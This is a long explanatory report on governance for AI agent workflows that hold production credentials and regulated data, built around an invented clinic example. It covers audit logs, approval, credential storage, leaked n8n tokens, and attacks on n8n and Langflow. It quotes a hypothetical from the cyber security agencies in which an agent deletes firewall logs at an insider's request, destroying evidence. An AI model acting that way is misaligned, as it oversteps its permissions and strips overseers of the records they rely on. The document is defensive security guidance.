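# AI agent workflows that hold production credentials and handle regulated data: logging, approval and governance

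## What an agent workflow is, and what logging and approval are for

An agent workflow is an automated sequence of steps in which an AI model chooses or carries out at least one step through tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The tools link the workflow to other systems, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service, so it can send, change or delete real information.

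Office automation is older than language models. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes established automation platforms whose vendors have added blocks that call a language model, for instance to summarise incoming messages or pass them to the responsible member of staff.

Agent builders, such as n8n, Langflow and Microsoft Copilot Studio, are products for assembling such workflows. The person who assembles a workflow, called the maker, arranges and connects blocks on a screen and fills in fields, often with little or no code. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview*, a maker does not need an extensive technical background. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) covers similar products from Google and UiPath. UiPath's product lets the maker describe a workflow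 in ordinary language and can combine AI agents, older software robots and people in one process.

The vendor and the maker each supply part of the agent. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, the maker fills in the blanks of a prompt template. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) concludes that with such agent-building tools, neither the platform nor the business user can fully see or control what the other has contributed.

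Agent workflows need closer attention when they hold production credentials and handle regulated data. A production credential is a password, key or token that gives access to a live system rather than a test copy. Regulated data is data that must be handled according to a law or a binding industry rule, such as patient records or card numbers. A workflow with both can, for example, change a patient's medical record while nobody is watching.

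Government cyber security agencies advise against much of this. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also say an agent should never have broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, listed "accountability gaps" among the risks when it announced the guidance on 1 May.

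### Fixed steps and steps that a model chooses

In a fixed automation, the maker sets every step in advance. Microsoft's documentation describes a trigger, the event that starts the run, and an action, the step that follows. For example, when an email arrives from your manager, the automation posts a message in the chat program Teams. The maker also writes any branches, such as sending large invoices to a different person than small ones. Microsoft states that the same input always produces the same output.

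A language model cannot act by itself because, as Weber explains, it can only produce text. The prompt has to list the available tools and explain how to call them. When the model's output contains a tool call and its arguments (the values to use), the surrounding software carries out the call and may pass the result back to the model for another round. That software also holds the credentials, so a model can cause a change in a database without ever having the password in its input.

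The maker of a workflow can give the model a little freedom or a lot. At the low end, the maker chooses the tool and lets the model fill in one argument. n8n's *Use AI for parameters* uses an email address as an example. The maker marks the field with the hint "email", and the model looks for an address in its context, in other tools and in the input data. If it finds none during a chat, it may ask the user. A workflow that runs at night has no user to ask, and if an email contains three addresses, the model has to choose between them.

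A model given more freedom also picks the tool. n8n's *Tools Agent* describes an agent step that can choose a tool to suit the task. Microsoft's Copilot Studio uses a language model as a planner, which turns a message or an event into an ordered list of steps for the software to execute. The planner chooses tools largely by how well their names and descriptions match the request, so a badly named tool can lead to the wrong action. In other agents, the model reasons, calls a tool, examines the result and repeats this loop until it judges the task complete, so nobody knows beforehand how many calls a run will take.

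Many workflows mix fixed and model-chosen steps. Microsoft lets people add an "agent node" to a fixed workflow, so that a model handles one step that needs judgement, such as evaluating supplier contracts that arrive in inconsistent formats, before the fixed steps resume. Microsoft's documentation states that the same input always produces the same output, but a Microsoft training page states that these flows, like AI prompts, can produce different outputs. The mix of steps may explain this inconsistency, since the order of the steps stays the same but the content passed between them may vary once one of them calls a model.

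An investigator can usually work out what a fixed automation did from its design and the input it received. When a model is part of the sequence, the investigator also needs a record from the run itself because, as ASD's ACSC points out, agents may act differently even when the prompts appear identical.

Weber notes that events or schedules typically start agent workflows, which then run unattended, and that people inspect intermediate results only at checkpoints built into the process. When someone creates an agent in HubSpot's Breeze, its actions require approval by default, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that agents with automatic triggers can operate in the background without approval.

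### An invented example: the clinic's nightly workflow

In this invented example, doctors refer patients to a clinic by email. Until recently, a receptionist typed the details into the patient database each morning. The practice manager, who is not a programmer, has now built a workflow in an agent builder to do this overnight.

At two o'clock the workflow opens the referrals mailbox and reads the new emails. It sends the text of each one to an outside company's language model, which returns the patient's name, date of birth, telephone number and reason for referral. The workflow writes these details to the live patient database, then posts a list of the new patients to the staff channel. It has four connections, and each needs its own credential.

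| Connection | What the workflow does there | Credential it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals mailbox | Reads new emails | A token that the email service issued when the practice manager signed in and gave consent |
| Model provider | Sends the email text and receives the extracted details | A key that identifies the clinic's account |
| Patient database | Adds and updates patient records | A username and password |
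| Staff messaging service | Posts the list of new patients | A token for the clinic's workspace |

All four are production credentials, and the practice manager did not type them into the workflow. n8n's *What are credentials?* explains that makers using that product create credentials separately, attach them to the steps that need them, and can use the same credential in several workflows.

The clinic's steps always run in the same order, but the model's output determines what goes into the database. Suppose a referral mentions both the patient's date of birth and her daughter's, and the model returns the daughter's. The workflow writes the wrong date using a valid password, and the database accepts it as it would the right one.

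The practice manager could also let the model search the database and decide whether to create a new record or update an old one. The workflow would need the same four credentials but could do more damage with them, because a model that confused two patients could now overwrite one patient's history with the other's details.

### What an audit log is for

An audit log is a record kept to show who did what, when and to which data. Definitions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary include "a chronological record of system activities" and a record that provides "documentary evidence of specific events", and a system can easily produce the first kind of record without producing the second.

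STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, which reproduces a set of NIST security requirements, requires organisations to keep logs "to the extent needed" to monitor, analyse, investigate and report unlawful or unauthorised activity. On that wording, a log is sufficient if it serves those uses, whatever its volume.

One use of logs is to detect misuse. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, from the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces a NIST control under which organisations review their audit records for inappropriate or unusual activity. The clinic's workflow normally adds about thirty patients a night. If its database password were suddenly used to read four thousand records, a log could reveal it, provided that a person or program reviewed the log.

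Investigation starts from a known problem and works backwards. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* lists what an audit record must establish under another NIST control: what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and which individuals or other entities were involved. If a receptionist finds the wrong date of birth, the clinic needs those facts to trace the error to a particular email and model answer, and then to check whether other records have the same error.

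The log may also be needed as evidence for someone outside the company. n8n's *AI Audit Trail* (2026) describes a loan-approval agent that reads a customer's financial records and declines the application. Months later a regulator asks why, and nobody can answer, because the company kept no record of what the model saw or decided. n8n sells an agent builder and so has an interest in the subject, but its distinction between operating data and an audit trail is sound. Engineers collect operating data to see whether a system is healthy now, and a sample of one run in ten may be enough for that, but it won't help a regulator who asks about a run outside the sample.

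A NIST control, which FedRAMP reproduces, requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf, performed an action. FedRAMP applies it to at least adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. FedRAMP has no authority over a private clinic's own systems, but its list closely fits the nightly workflow, which receives emails, adds and modifies patient records, and sends messages.

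### What prior approval is for

Approval settles in advance who may change a system, who may access which data, and who is accountable for the decision. In the clinic, someone other than the practice manager should have considered whether patients' emails may go to an outside company, and whether a program may write to the patient database without a person checking each entry. These decisions have to come first because some mistakes cannot be reversed. A log can show that the text of a referral went to the model provider, but by then the clinic cannot get it back.

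Approval also has a narrower sense, in which a person approves a single action while the workflow runs. Microsoft tells makers to sort an agent's actions into those it may take without confirmation, those the user must confirm in the conversation, and those that need offline approval, for example from an administrator. Weber writes that some workflows stop for a person on every run, while others stop only when a decision is critical or the system's confidence falls below a threshold. Such a check could catch the wrong date of birth, but it does not settle whether the workflow should hold the database password.

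Approving a fixed automation means approving a known list of actions, but when a model picks the actions, the approver is agreeing to everything the credentials permit, including actions the maker never intended. ASD's ACSC illustrates this with a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to the company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, destroying evidence, because it was given overly broad permissions that allow the deletion even though the request comes from outside the privileged IT group.

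Approval can also become outdated. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its access and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action took place under a trusted identity, and the organisation detects the attack late. Both scenarios are hypothetical. The agencies also warn that governance designed for people does not always work for AI agents.

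### Four meanings of a missing logging requirement

People often complain that agent workflows operate without logging requirements. This could mean any of four situations, each with its own remedy, and later sections test which of them holds.

Possibly no rule applies. If the clinic's workflow only reordered printer paper, it would handle no patient data, and quite possibly nobody outside the clinic could demand a record of what it did. Anyone who thought one necessary would have to argue for a new rule.

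A rule may apply to agents without mentioning them. The NIST control on proof, for example, refers to a process acting on behalf of an individual, which is broad enough to include a nightly workflow, although it does not mention language models. A practice manager who searched such a rule for "AI agent" would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the clinic had no duty. The clinic would need to read the rule carefully, perhaps with official guidance.

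In other cases a rule plainly applies but the organisation doesn't follow it. The practice manager may not know of the duty, or may assume that the agent builder handles it. If a patient asks who has seen her file, the clinic has nothing to show her, just as if there were no rule. A new law would add little in these cases, because the problem is a lack of training, supervision or enforcement under the existing one.

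Last, logs may exist but not contain enough to answer the question. Suppose the mailbox log shows that the workflow read thirty-one emails, the model provider's log shows thirty-one requests, and the database log shows thirty-one changes by the same account. Even if all three are accurate, the clinic cannot tell where the wrong date of birth came from unless the logs link that change to the email and the model's answer behind it. ASD's ACSC describes the same difficulty in systems where several agents share a task and fragmented logs make it hard to explain an outcome or demonstrate compliance. A manager can easily miss this problem by asking only whether the workflow keeps logs.

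## How workflows come to hold production credentials

The clinic's database log shows thirty-one changes by one account. How the practice manager gave the workflow its password determines whose account that is and what else it is allowed to do in the database. Workflows commonly get credentials in one of five ways. A maker can type a key into a workflow step, save it in a credential store, or connect the workflow with the maker's own login. A user can grant access through OAuth, a standard way of giving a program limited access to an account. Or an administrator can create a service account, which belongs to the program rather than a person.

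The routes overlap, because a credential store determines only where a secret is kept. The stored password may open the practice manager's account or a service account, and the workflow gets that account's permissions. To find out what a workflow can do, you need to know both where its credential is kept and whose account it opens.

### A key typed into a workflow step

The quickest way to give a step a credential is to paste a key into one of its fields. The key then becomes part of the workflow's definition, which lists the steps and their settings. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, writes in The Hacker News that n8n's API returns complete definitions, so a key typed into a step may appear in plain text. Anyone who can open or export the workflow may also get the key.

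The workflow gets every permission the key carries. It keeps them until the key expires or the account's administrator cancels the key at the service that issued it. Deleting the step from the workflow does not cancel the key.

Much of the risk comes from copies of workflows, which can include the credentials stored in them. GitGuardian found an n8n installation that automatically backed up its workflow definitions to a public GitHub repository. One step contained a key for logging in to a server. GitHub kept every earlier version of the files, and the key still worked when the researchers found it.

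GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that 28.65 million new passwords, keys and certificates were written directly into public GitHub code in 2025, up 34% from 2024. The count covers all kinds of software, so it shows how often people leave keys in files but not how many came from agent workflows.

### A credential store

A maker who uses a credential store enters the password once, on a separate screen. n8n encrypts the password before saving it to the database, according to n8n's *Set a custom encryption key*. The workflow's definition contains only a reference to the password, so a colleague who receives an exported copy of the workflow doesn't receive the password itself.

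The store does not limit what the password permits. If the password opens an administrator's account, the workflow can do whatever the administrator can, for as long as the password works. The store does control which colleagues may use the credential. n8n's *Share credentials securely* describes a "Can use" role, which lets a colleague run and publish workflows with a credential but not see or edit its details. The owner can later withdraw the role, which ends the colleague's access through n8n, but the password still works, in the database and anywhere else that someone has saved it.

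Cloudera's agent builder, Agent Studio, keeps model keys and other credentials in project settings, where everyone with the Contributor role on the project can read them. Cloudera advises customers to use a separate key for each workflow where the provider allows it, and to replace keys immediately when a contributor leaves. With separate keys, an administrator can cancel one workflow's key without stopping the others, and can see from the provider's usage figures which workflow made which calls.

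### The maker's own login

Some platforms give an agent its own account, but agents often work through the OAuth grant or key of the employee who set them up (Markovic, 2026). An agent that a sales manager builds in a customer database can reach whatever that manager can reach. In *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, Markovic reports on data that Nudge Security, a security vendor, collected from its customers' systems. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own permission settings for the security team to check.

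Nudge Security's customers have all bought a product for finding such tools, so other organisations may have more or fewer agents. Regardless of the number, a workflow connected with a person's login inherits all of that person's permissions, including those it doesn't need.

This access lasts as long as the person's account and the connection do. Nudge Security notes that it may stay the same when the workflow's maker changes roles. If the clinic's practice manager moved to the accounts department, the workflow could keep writing to patient records with a login that nobody had reviewed. The clinic also has a reason to leave the account open if the manager leaves, because closing it would stop the workflow at two o'clock the next morning.

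Either the maker or the connected system's administrator can revoke the access. But when an employee and the workflow share a password, neither can cut off the workflow without also cutting off the employee. The connected system's log also records both under the employee's name, so an investigator cannot easily tell which changes the employee made by hand.

### Maker-provided credentials in Copilot Studio

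When the maker of an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio connects a tool with a personal login and then shares the agent, everyone who uses it acts through the maker's account. Microsoft calls this maker-provided credentials. If the practice manager built an agent that looks up patients and shared it with the receptionists, a receptionist could use it to get a record that her own account would not open. Microsoft warns of this kind of oversharing. On an older page, it recommends the maker's credentials for low-risk uses, such as finding the support team's telephone number for a postcode, and the user's own sign-in where only certain people may see the data.

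Administrators can block maker-provided credentials. The block is off by default, according to both Microsoft's documentation and its announcement as republished by itelio, so makers may choose either type of credential until an administrator changes the setting. The republished announcement gives 25 August 2026 as the date for general availability.

An administrator can turn on the block for one environment (a separate area with its own agents and settings) or for a group of environments. It covers existing agents as well as new ones. When it is on, users have to sign in when an agent needs a connected service, and the agent can do only what their accounts allow.

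When an administrator blocks maker-provided credentials, an agent that starts on a schedule fails because it has no user to sign in. The block covers stored keys of every type, so an administrator can't use it to forbid the practice manager's personal login while still allowing a restricted key made for the workflow. Microsoft suggests the block for sensitive or production environments where people share agents, and a clinic would probably run its overnight work in one. The clinic could move the nightly workflow to its own environment and allow maker-provided credentials only there, but someone would then have to watch that environment closely.

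### A user's OAuth grant

With OAuth, a person signs in at the service and clicks "allow", and the service gives the program a token, so the program never receives the password. The clinic's workflow uses such a token to read the referrals mailbox.

The token gives the workflow some or all of that person's permissions. For example, n8n's *Changelog* describes a new Excel step that accepts either a grant to read files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, or a grant to read and write them. A workflow that only reads spreadsheets needs only the read grant, even if the person who clicks "allow" can edit every file.

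If the maker authorises the connection, everyone who runs the workflow uses the maker's access. If each user connects their own account, the workflow uses the access of whoever runs it. n8n's *End-user credentials* describes a workflow that summarises the Gmail inbox of the person who starts it. n8n still labels this feature a preview, tells customers not to rely on it in production, and offers it only on its Enterprise plan. By default, an n8n credential is fixed and opens the same account no matter who runs the workflow.

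A single token may expire quickly, but the software can usually obtain new ones while the grant remains active. According to Markovic, employees often stop using a tool long before anyone cancels its grant. In 2025, attackers stole tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool from Salesloft, and used them to take Salesforce data from hundreds of companies.

The person who clicked "allow" can normally withdraw the grant. Copilot Studio has a page where users can revoke permissions when they have finished with an agent. A company's administrator can often revoke grants too, but has to know they exist. An ordinary grant also provides less information than a delegated token, which names the agent as well as the person.

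### A service account

A service account has whatever permissions an administrator gave it. It keeps working when employees leave, and the administrator can disable it without locking anyone out. It is also easy to forget, because no departure or change of job prompts anyone to review it.

n8n's Excel step offers this route under the name "sign in as an app", for workflows that run with no user present. Cloudera recommends service accounts for production and shared workflows, and tells customers not to put employees' own credentials in project settings. In Agent Studio only a project or site administrator can deploy a workflow this way, and someone must first have added the service account as an administrator of the project. That role seems generous for a workflow whose job may be to add rows to one table.

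GitGuardian advises companies to create a dedicated key, token or service identity for each workflow or narrow group of workflows. If five workflows share one account, the database log shows the same name for all five.

Many organisations let agents share credentials with other programs. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which makes tools for building and testing APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program that calls the API. About four in ten had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents. About a third of the companies had given every agent its own identity.

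Among companies that Postman calls API-first, which design the interface before the software around it, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that were not API-first at all. The API-first companies were also more likely to keep a list of their agents and give each one an identity, so the higher figure doesn't mean that they were careless in general. They run many more agents, some with shared credentials and others with their own.

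These are respondents' accounts of their own companies, and Postman's researchers caution that executives and directors are over-represented in the API-first group and may not know what their teams do every day. Only a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production, so if the three in ten covers all respondents, some of them must be describing trials or plans. Postman also has a product to sell, Passport. Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, describes how the company built it to deal with its own scattered credentials and concluded that the whole industry needed it.

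### The clinic's database password

The clinic's patient database accepts a username and password, which rules out one of the five routes. The other four would each give the workflow different powers.

| Route | What the workflow could do | How long it would last | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password typed into a step | Anything the account behind the password may do | Until someone changes the password | The database administrator; deleting the step would leave the password valid |
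| Password in the credential store | Anything the account behind the password may do | Until someone changes the password or deletes the stored copy | The database administrator; the credential's owner could also stop its use inside the agent builder |
| Practice manager's own login | Anything the manager may do, perhaps including deleting patients | Until the manager's password changes or the clinic closes the account | The manager or the database administrator, but the manager would lose access too |
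| A user's OAuth grant | Nothing, because this database does not accept OAuth | – | – |
| Service account | Only what the administrator allows, such as adding and updating records | Until the administrator disables it | The database administrator, without affecting any employee |

The clinic would do best to create a service account for this one workflow and keep its password in the credential store. The account should be able to add and update records but not delete them or export the whole table. This would limit what a thief could do with the password, and the database log would show the workflow's changes separately from the practice manager's. It would not prevent the wrong date of birth, because the workflow still needs to update records.

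### One key for every stored credential

Moving passwords from workflow steps into a store removes many scattered copies but gathers the passwords in one place. In n8n, a single key encrypts them all.

n8n creates this master key at random when it first starts. n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* describes a design with two layers. A data key encrypts the credentials, and the owner of a self-hosted installation can replace it from a settings page. The master key encrypts the data keys and never changes. Until now owners have had to switch on the replaceable data key themselves. It is on by default from version 3.0, which n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* lists as an early access release.

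Replacing the data key in n8n does not immediately re-encrypt stored credentials. Each credential stays under the old key until someone updates it, so a database password that nobody edits remains under that key. Replacing the data key also doesn't protect against someone who has both the master key and the database, because they can unlock the old and new data keys.

GitGuardian explains that a thief with those two things can read every stored credential without contacting n8n again. A default installation keeps both on the same server. n8n has no command for changing the master key of an existing database, so a company whose key leaks has to set up a new instance and database and move its workflows and credentials across. It must then replace each credential at the service that issued it, because a new master key doesn't invalidate the credentials the thief can already read. The clinic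 would have to do this at four services, while a company with several hundred connections would have several hundred credentials to replace.

Administrators can also set the master key themselves, and some choose weak ones. GitGuardian identified 31,793 n8n instances on the internet, of which 4,398 exposed an identifier derived from the key. For 129 of these, or about 3%, the identifier matched a weak key that had already appeared on GitHub. GitGuardian looked only for keys it already knew, so other instances may also have guessable keys. Since version 2.25.6, n8n no longer exposes the identifier in the same form.

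Separate projects on an n8n instance still share the same key. According to n8n's *Organize work in projects*, projects control who can see and change workflows and credentials, but every project on an instance runs on the same deployment and database. GitGuardian therefore recommends separate instances for separate teams or business units, each holding only the credentials it needs. GitGuardian has an interest in making the danger sound large, but a company can follow this advice without buying its products.

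### Using a credential without seeing it

Encryption protects passwords in a stolen copy of the database, unless the key was stolen too. It doesn't protect them from a colleague who has permission to use the credential, because n8n has to decrypt the password for every run.

Suppose the practice manager shares the database credential with a receptionist so that she can run the workflow by hand when the manager is on holiday. The receptionist's role prevents her from seeing the password but lets her attach the credential to a workflow of her own. If the account behind the credential can read the whole patient table, her workflow can too. The database would record her workflow's access under the same account as the original workflow's.

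n8n's rules on credential access were once looser. In *Security risk using credentials from other users in the same n8n instance?*, a post on n8n's forum, konradsl complained that a new step could select another user's Outlook credential by default, and that this had happened by accident. The reply was that n8n had intentionally let anyone with access to a workflow use its credentials. By July 2026, n8n stated that people who received a workflow without its credentials could run it but not edit the steps that used them.

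A release on 27 October 2026 tightened this further. Every run now acts as a person and can use only the credentials that person is allowed to use. Teammates without permission to use a credential can see that a workflow uses it, but they cannot run or publish the workflow with it or view the data it returned. Already published workflows keep running, so a company that upgrades still has to review them. The change does not affect the receptionist's case, because the practice manager gave her permission.

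GitGuardian tested what someone with permission to build workflows can do with stored credentials, using an n8n installation it had set up for the purpose. With a token from a sufficiently privileged account, its researchers used a stored OpenAI credential to run their own prompts without seeing the key. In another test they obtained the key. The installation was fully patched, and the researchers used only documented n8n functions. An organisation that lets someone build workflows with a credential is therefore close to giving that person the credential.

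Hidden values have also leaked by mistake. GitLab's *CVE-2026-65589* (2026) describes a flaw in certain n8n steps that call a language model. n8n masked part of the credential on the screen but wrote it in plain text into the execution record, which can also hold the full input and output of each step. Any logged-in user with access to those records could read the key. The flaw affected only workflows with custom headers, which are extra fields that some services require with each request.

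Large companies can keep their secrets in a system outside n8n and let n8n fetch them. From version 3.0, however, every project editor and project administrator gets access to these external secrets by default, unless the company creates stricter roles before it upgrades.

### Leaked n8n tokens and keys without expiry dates

n8n also issues keys of its own, called API tokens, so that other programs can control it. Such a token gives its holder the permissions of the n8n user who created it. If that user is an administrator, the token may reach workflow definitions, past runs and every connected service.

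In 2026 GitGuardian measured how many leaked n8n tokens still worked. It collected every n8n token it had found in public GitHub code since April 2025, along with the address of the n8n installation from the same code. It then sent each installation a read-only request and recorded whether n8n accepted the token.

| Stage of the scan | Number |
|---|---|
| Different leaked tokens | 4,576 |
| Different hostnames (internet addresses of installations) | 1,255 |
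| Instances that GitGuardian could reach | 896 |
| Instances that accepted at least one leaked token | 321 |

The 321 instances make up 36% of those GitGuardian could reach and 26% of all the hostnames. Neither percentage applies to n8n users in general, because the scan started with installations whose tokens had already leaked. Valadon says more than 100,000 n8n instances are visible on the internet. GitGuardian checked that the tokens worked, but did not look for misuse or try to take data from anyone's system.

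A leaked token matters much less if it soon stops working. n8n introduced a default lifetime of 30 days in February 2025, but older tokens often had no expiry date, and neither did many of those in the scan. Such a token works until someone deletes it, and a maker who doesn't know it leaked has no reason to delete it. The default apparently hasn't ended the problem, since a sample token in Valadon's article is dated June 2026 and has no expiry date.

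Many of the tokens seemed to belong to instance owners or administrators, probably because those people set up the connections. Some had leaked through settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, after users approved commands containing the tokens and later published the files with their code. About 30% of the 321 instances ran on n8n's own cloud or similar managed services, so managed hosting did not prevent the leaks.

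GitGuardian also checked 372 keys of a newer type, which let AI assistants call n8n workflows, and found seven still valid, or about 2%. This can't be compared directly with the 36% figure, which is the share of installations with at least one working token, not the share of tokens that worked.

The researchers reported their findings to three hosting companies and four individual companies. One host and three of the individual companies never replied. The fourth cancelled its token immediately and paid the researchers $1,200. Cancelling the token may not be enough, because anyone who had it could already have used or copied the credentials it gave access to. GitGuardian recommends checking what the account could reach and replacing any credentials that may have been exposed. This check may find little in n8n itself, because deleting a workflow also removes its execution records from view.

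### Attacks on n8n and Langflow

An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the agent builder. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover* reports two such flaws found by the vendor Pillar Security. Each let any logged-in user take control of the server and steal every stored credential, on both self-hosted servers and n8n's cloud. n8n repaired the first, but a second flaw that bypassed the repair came to light 24 hours later. Version 2.4.0, released in January 2026, fixed both.

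Pillar Security told users of affected versions to upgrade, replace the encryption key and assume that every stored credential might have been stolen. Under n8n's current documentation, replacing that key requires moving to a new instance. Pillar Security had shown that theft was possible but had not shown that any had occurred. Attackers did exploit another n8n flaw, which CISA, the American cyber security agency, added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 11 March 2026. At the end of that month, GitGuardian found that 58% of the instances it scanned ran a version with at least one known security problem.

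There is more direct evidence of attackers taking credentials from Langflow. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and attacks, set up real but deliberately vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys and recorded the attacks. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity report more than 15,000 successful attempts, which used three different flaws. They knew of one exploited Langflow flaw before 2026 and added eleven more during 2026. CISA also lists five of those eleven, so the vendor is not the only source of evidence for the increase.

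The 15,000 attempts show that attackers look for Langflow servers and can get into unprotected ones. One attacker may account for thousands of attempts, and every target was a decoy, so the number doesn't measure how many companies have lost credentials. VulnCheck also saw hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers still active on the internet.

Reiter and colleagues describe two attackers in detail. One got into a decoy on 20 May 2026, eight days after VulnCheck put it online. Ten days later, the attacker ran a program that searched the server for credentials and sent what it found to an outside address, in about twenty seconds. VulnCheck thinks the attacker probably wanted the credentials to reach other systems in the company. The other attacker used a different decoy to mine cryptocurrency, switched off the server's audit logging on 10 June, and was still active there on 25 June.

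## Where regulated data goes during a run

The clinic's four credentials give the nightly workflow access to four systems. Patients' details pass through all four and the agent builder, and each may keep a copy. The practice manager intended some of these copies, such as the new row in the patient database, but default settings create the rest.

### One referral, from the mailbox to the staff channel

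The referral that mentions both the patient's date of birth and her daughter's might also contain a page of medical history. The original email stays in the mailbox after the workflow reads it.

The clinic needs only four facts (the patient's name, date of birth, telephone number and reason for referral), but the workflow can't pick them out before the model reads the email. It therefore sends the model provider the whole text in the prompt, including the medical history and the daughter's date of birth. The four facts then go into the patient database, and the patient's name goes to the staff channel, where staff without a database account can read it.

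If the clinic uses n8n, there is also an execution record. By default, n8n saves the data of both successful and failed runs in its own database, according to n8n's *Executions*. The record can hold the input and output of every step, so the same referral may appear in it several times.

n8n's *Manage execution data* explains that n8n deletes a finished run after 14 days, or earlier if the total passes 10,000 runs. The clinic's workflow runs once a night and would never reach that total alone. But the limit covers every workflow on the installation, so a busy one elsewhere could push out the clinic's records early.

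n8n never automatically deletes a run that someone has tagged or rated, so a maker who tags a run as a good example also keeps the patient details in it. Attachments can also remain after n8n deletes their runs. If an administrator moves file storage from Amazon S3 to the server's own disk, n8n cleans up only the new location, so scanned letters from before the move stay in S3.

Colleagues can read an execution record if they have access to the run and are allowed to use the workflow's credentials. Anyone who can open n8n's database directly can read the patients' details in these records.

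### What the model provider keeps

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer to comply with the law or prevent harm. Some of its interfaces also store a second copy. The Responses interface keeps response data for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, while the Chat Completions interface generally doesn't store this second copy. OpenAI doesn't train its models on this data unless the customer opts in.

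Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse logs. OpenAI has to approve each application, and the arrangement doesn't cover uploaded files or saved conversations, which OpenAI keeps until the customer deletes them. The model may call tools on another company's server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. That company's policy determines how long it keeps the data.

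Two Anthropic documents describe its default API data retention differently. *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion of inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions. *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models that require 30 days. Both can be true, but a cautious clinic would plan for 30 days of retention.

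Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the models that require data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* attributes this requirement to attacks that become visible only when Anthropic compares many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read content that automated systems have flagged, and a log records each access. Choosing Claude Fable 5 doesn't by itself end a customer's zero-retention agreement, because Anthropic rejects the request until someone turns on retention.

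Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for health data covered by American law. It blocks most features that the contract doesn't cover, such as file storage, but still allows requests that use certain uncovered tools. The clinic would also have to keep patients' details out of the template that defines the structure of the model's answer, because Anthropic can cache that template for up to 24 hours without the protection it gives to prompts and responses. Listing real patients' names as permitted values, for example, would put them in the less protected cache.

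### Agent memory and document indexes

The clinic's workflow starts each night with nothing carried over from earlier runs. If the practice manager gave the agent a memory, details from one referral could remain available in later runs. With OpenAI's stored conversations, for example, they would stay until someone deleted them.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio automatically saves a transcript of each conversation, including the maker's own test chats. By default, makers can view and download transcripts for agents they can access, but they need an additional role to view them in Power Apps, Microsoft's tool for building business applications. A default job deletes transcripts after 30 days, and administrators can change that period or turn off saving. Saving can continue for up to 24 hours after they turn it off, and transcripts already saved remain.

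UiPath's *Use of customer data with Agents* describes traces that contain inputs, outputs and tool calls. Agent memory is optional, but UiPath also stores prompts and test runs from the design stage. Someone who tests a prompt on a real referral may therefore leave a copy of the referral in UiPath's storage before the workflow goes live. UiPath advises customers to keep sensitive data out of an agent's design settings.

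A document index stores passages from documents so that a model can search them. OpenAI calls such an index a vector store and keeps it until the customer deletes it. If the practice manager had uploaded last year's referral emails to help the model recognise their format, deleting those emails from the mailbox would not remove their text from the index.

### Telemetry and error messages

Many products send telemetry in a common format called OpenTelemetry, in which the record of one operation is called a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to capture prompts and responses by default, because they are often large and sensitive. A span can still record the model's name, the time and the amount of text processed.

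Products follow this advice unevenly. According to Apache Airflow's *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)*, spans leave out message text unless someone turns it on. AI SDK, a toolkit for developers, records inputs and outputs by default once a developer has connected telemetry, according to its *Telemetry* documentation. Mistral's *Workflow observability* explains that the company's workflow product sends logs and traces to Mistral's own hosted platform by default.

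n8n's basic spans contain identifiers, status and the number of items processed. But Pydantic, which sells a monitoring service, reports that n8n 2.33.0 and later also create spans for agent steps by default when OpenTelemetry is on. These can contain prompts, tool arguments and results. A clinic that turned on tracing to measure delays could upgrade n8n and start sending referrals to its monitoring service.

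Error messages can carry personal data even when content capture is off, as Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes for Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Current versions of Cowork leave out prompts and tool inputs by default, but always export users' email addresses, the paths of connected folders and API error messages. An error message sometimes repeats part of the request that caused it, so a failed request could expose a sentence from a referral.

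In the clinic's basic workflow, one referral can end up in six places: the mailbox, the execution record, OpenAI's abuse log, OpenAI's stored response, the patient database and the staff channel. Adding memory, a document index and telemetry that records content would bring the total to nine.

| Copy | Who holds it | How long by default | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original email | Email service | Depends on the mailbox's settings | Anyone with access to the mailbox |
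| n8n execution record | The clinic, or n8n if it hosts the installation | 14 days, or less above 10,000 runs | Colleagues with the right permissions; anyone with direct access to the database |
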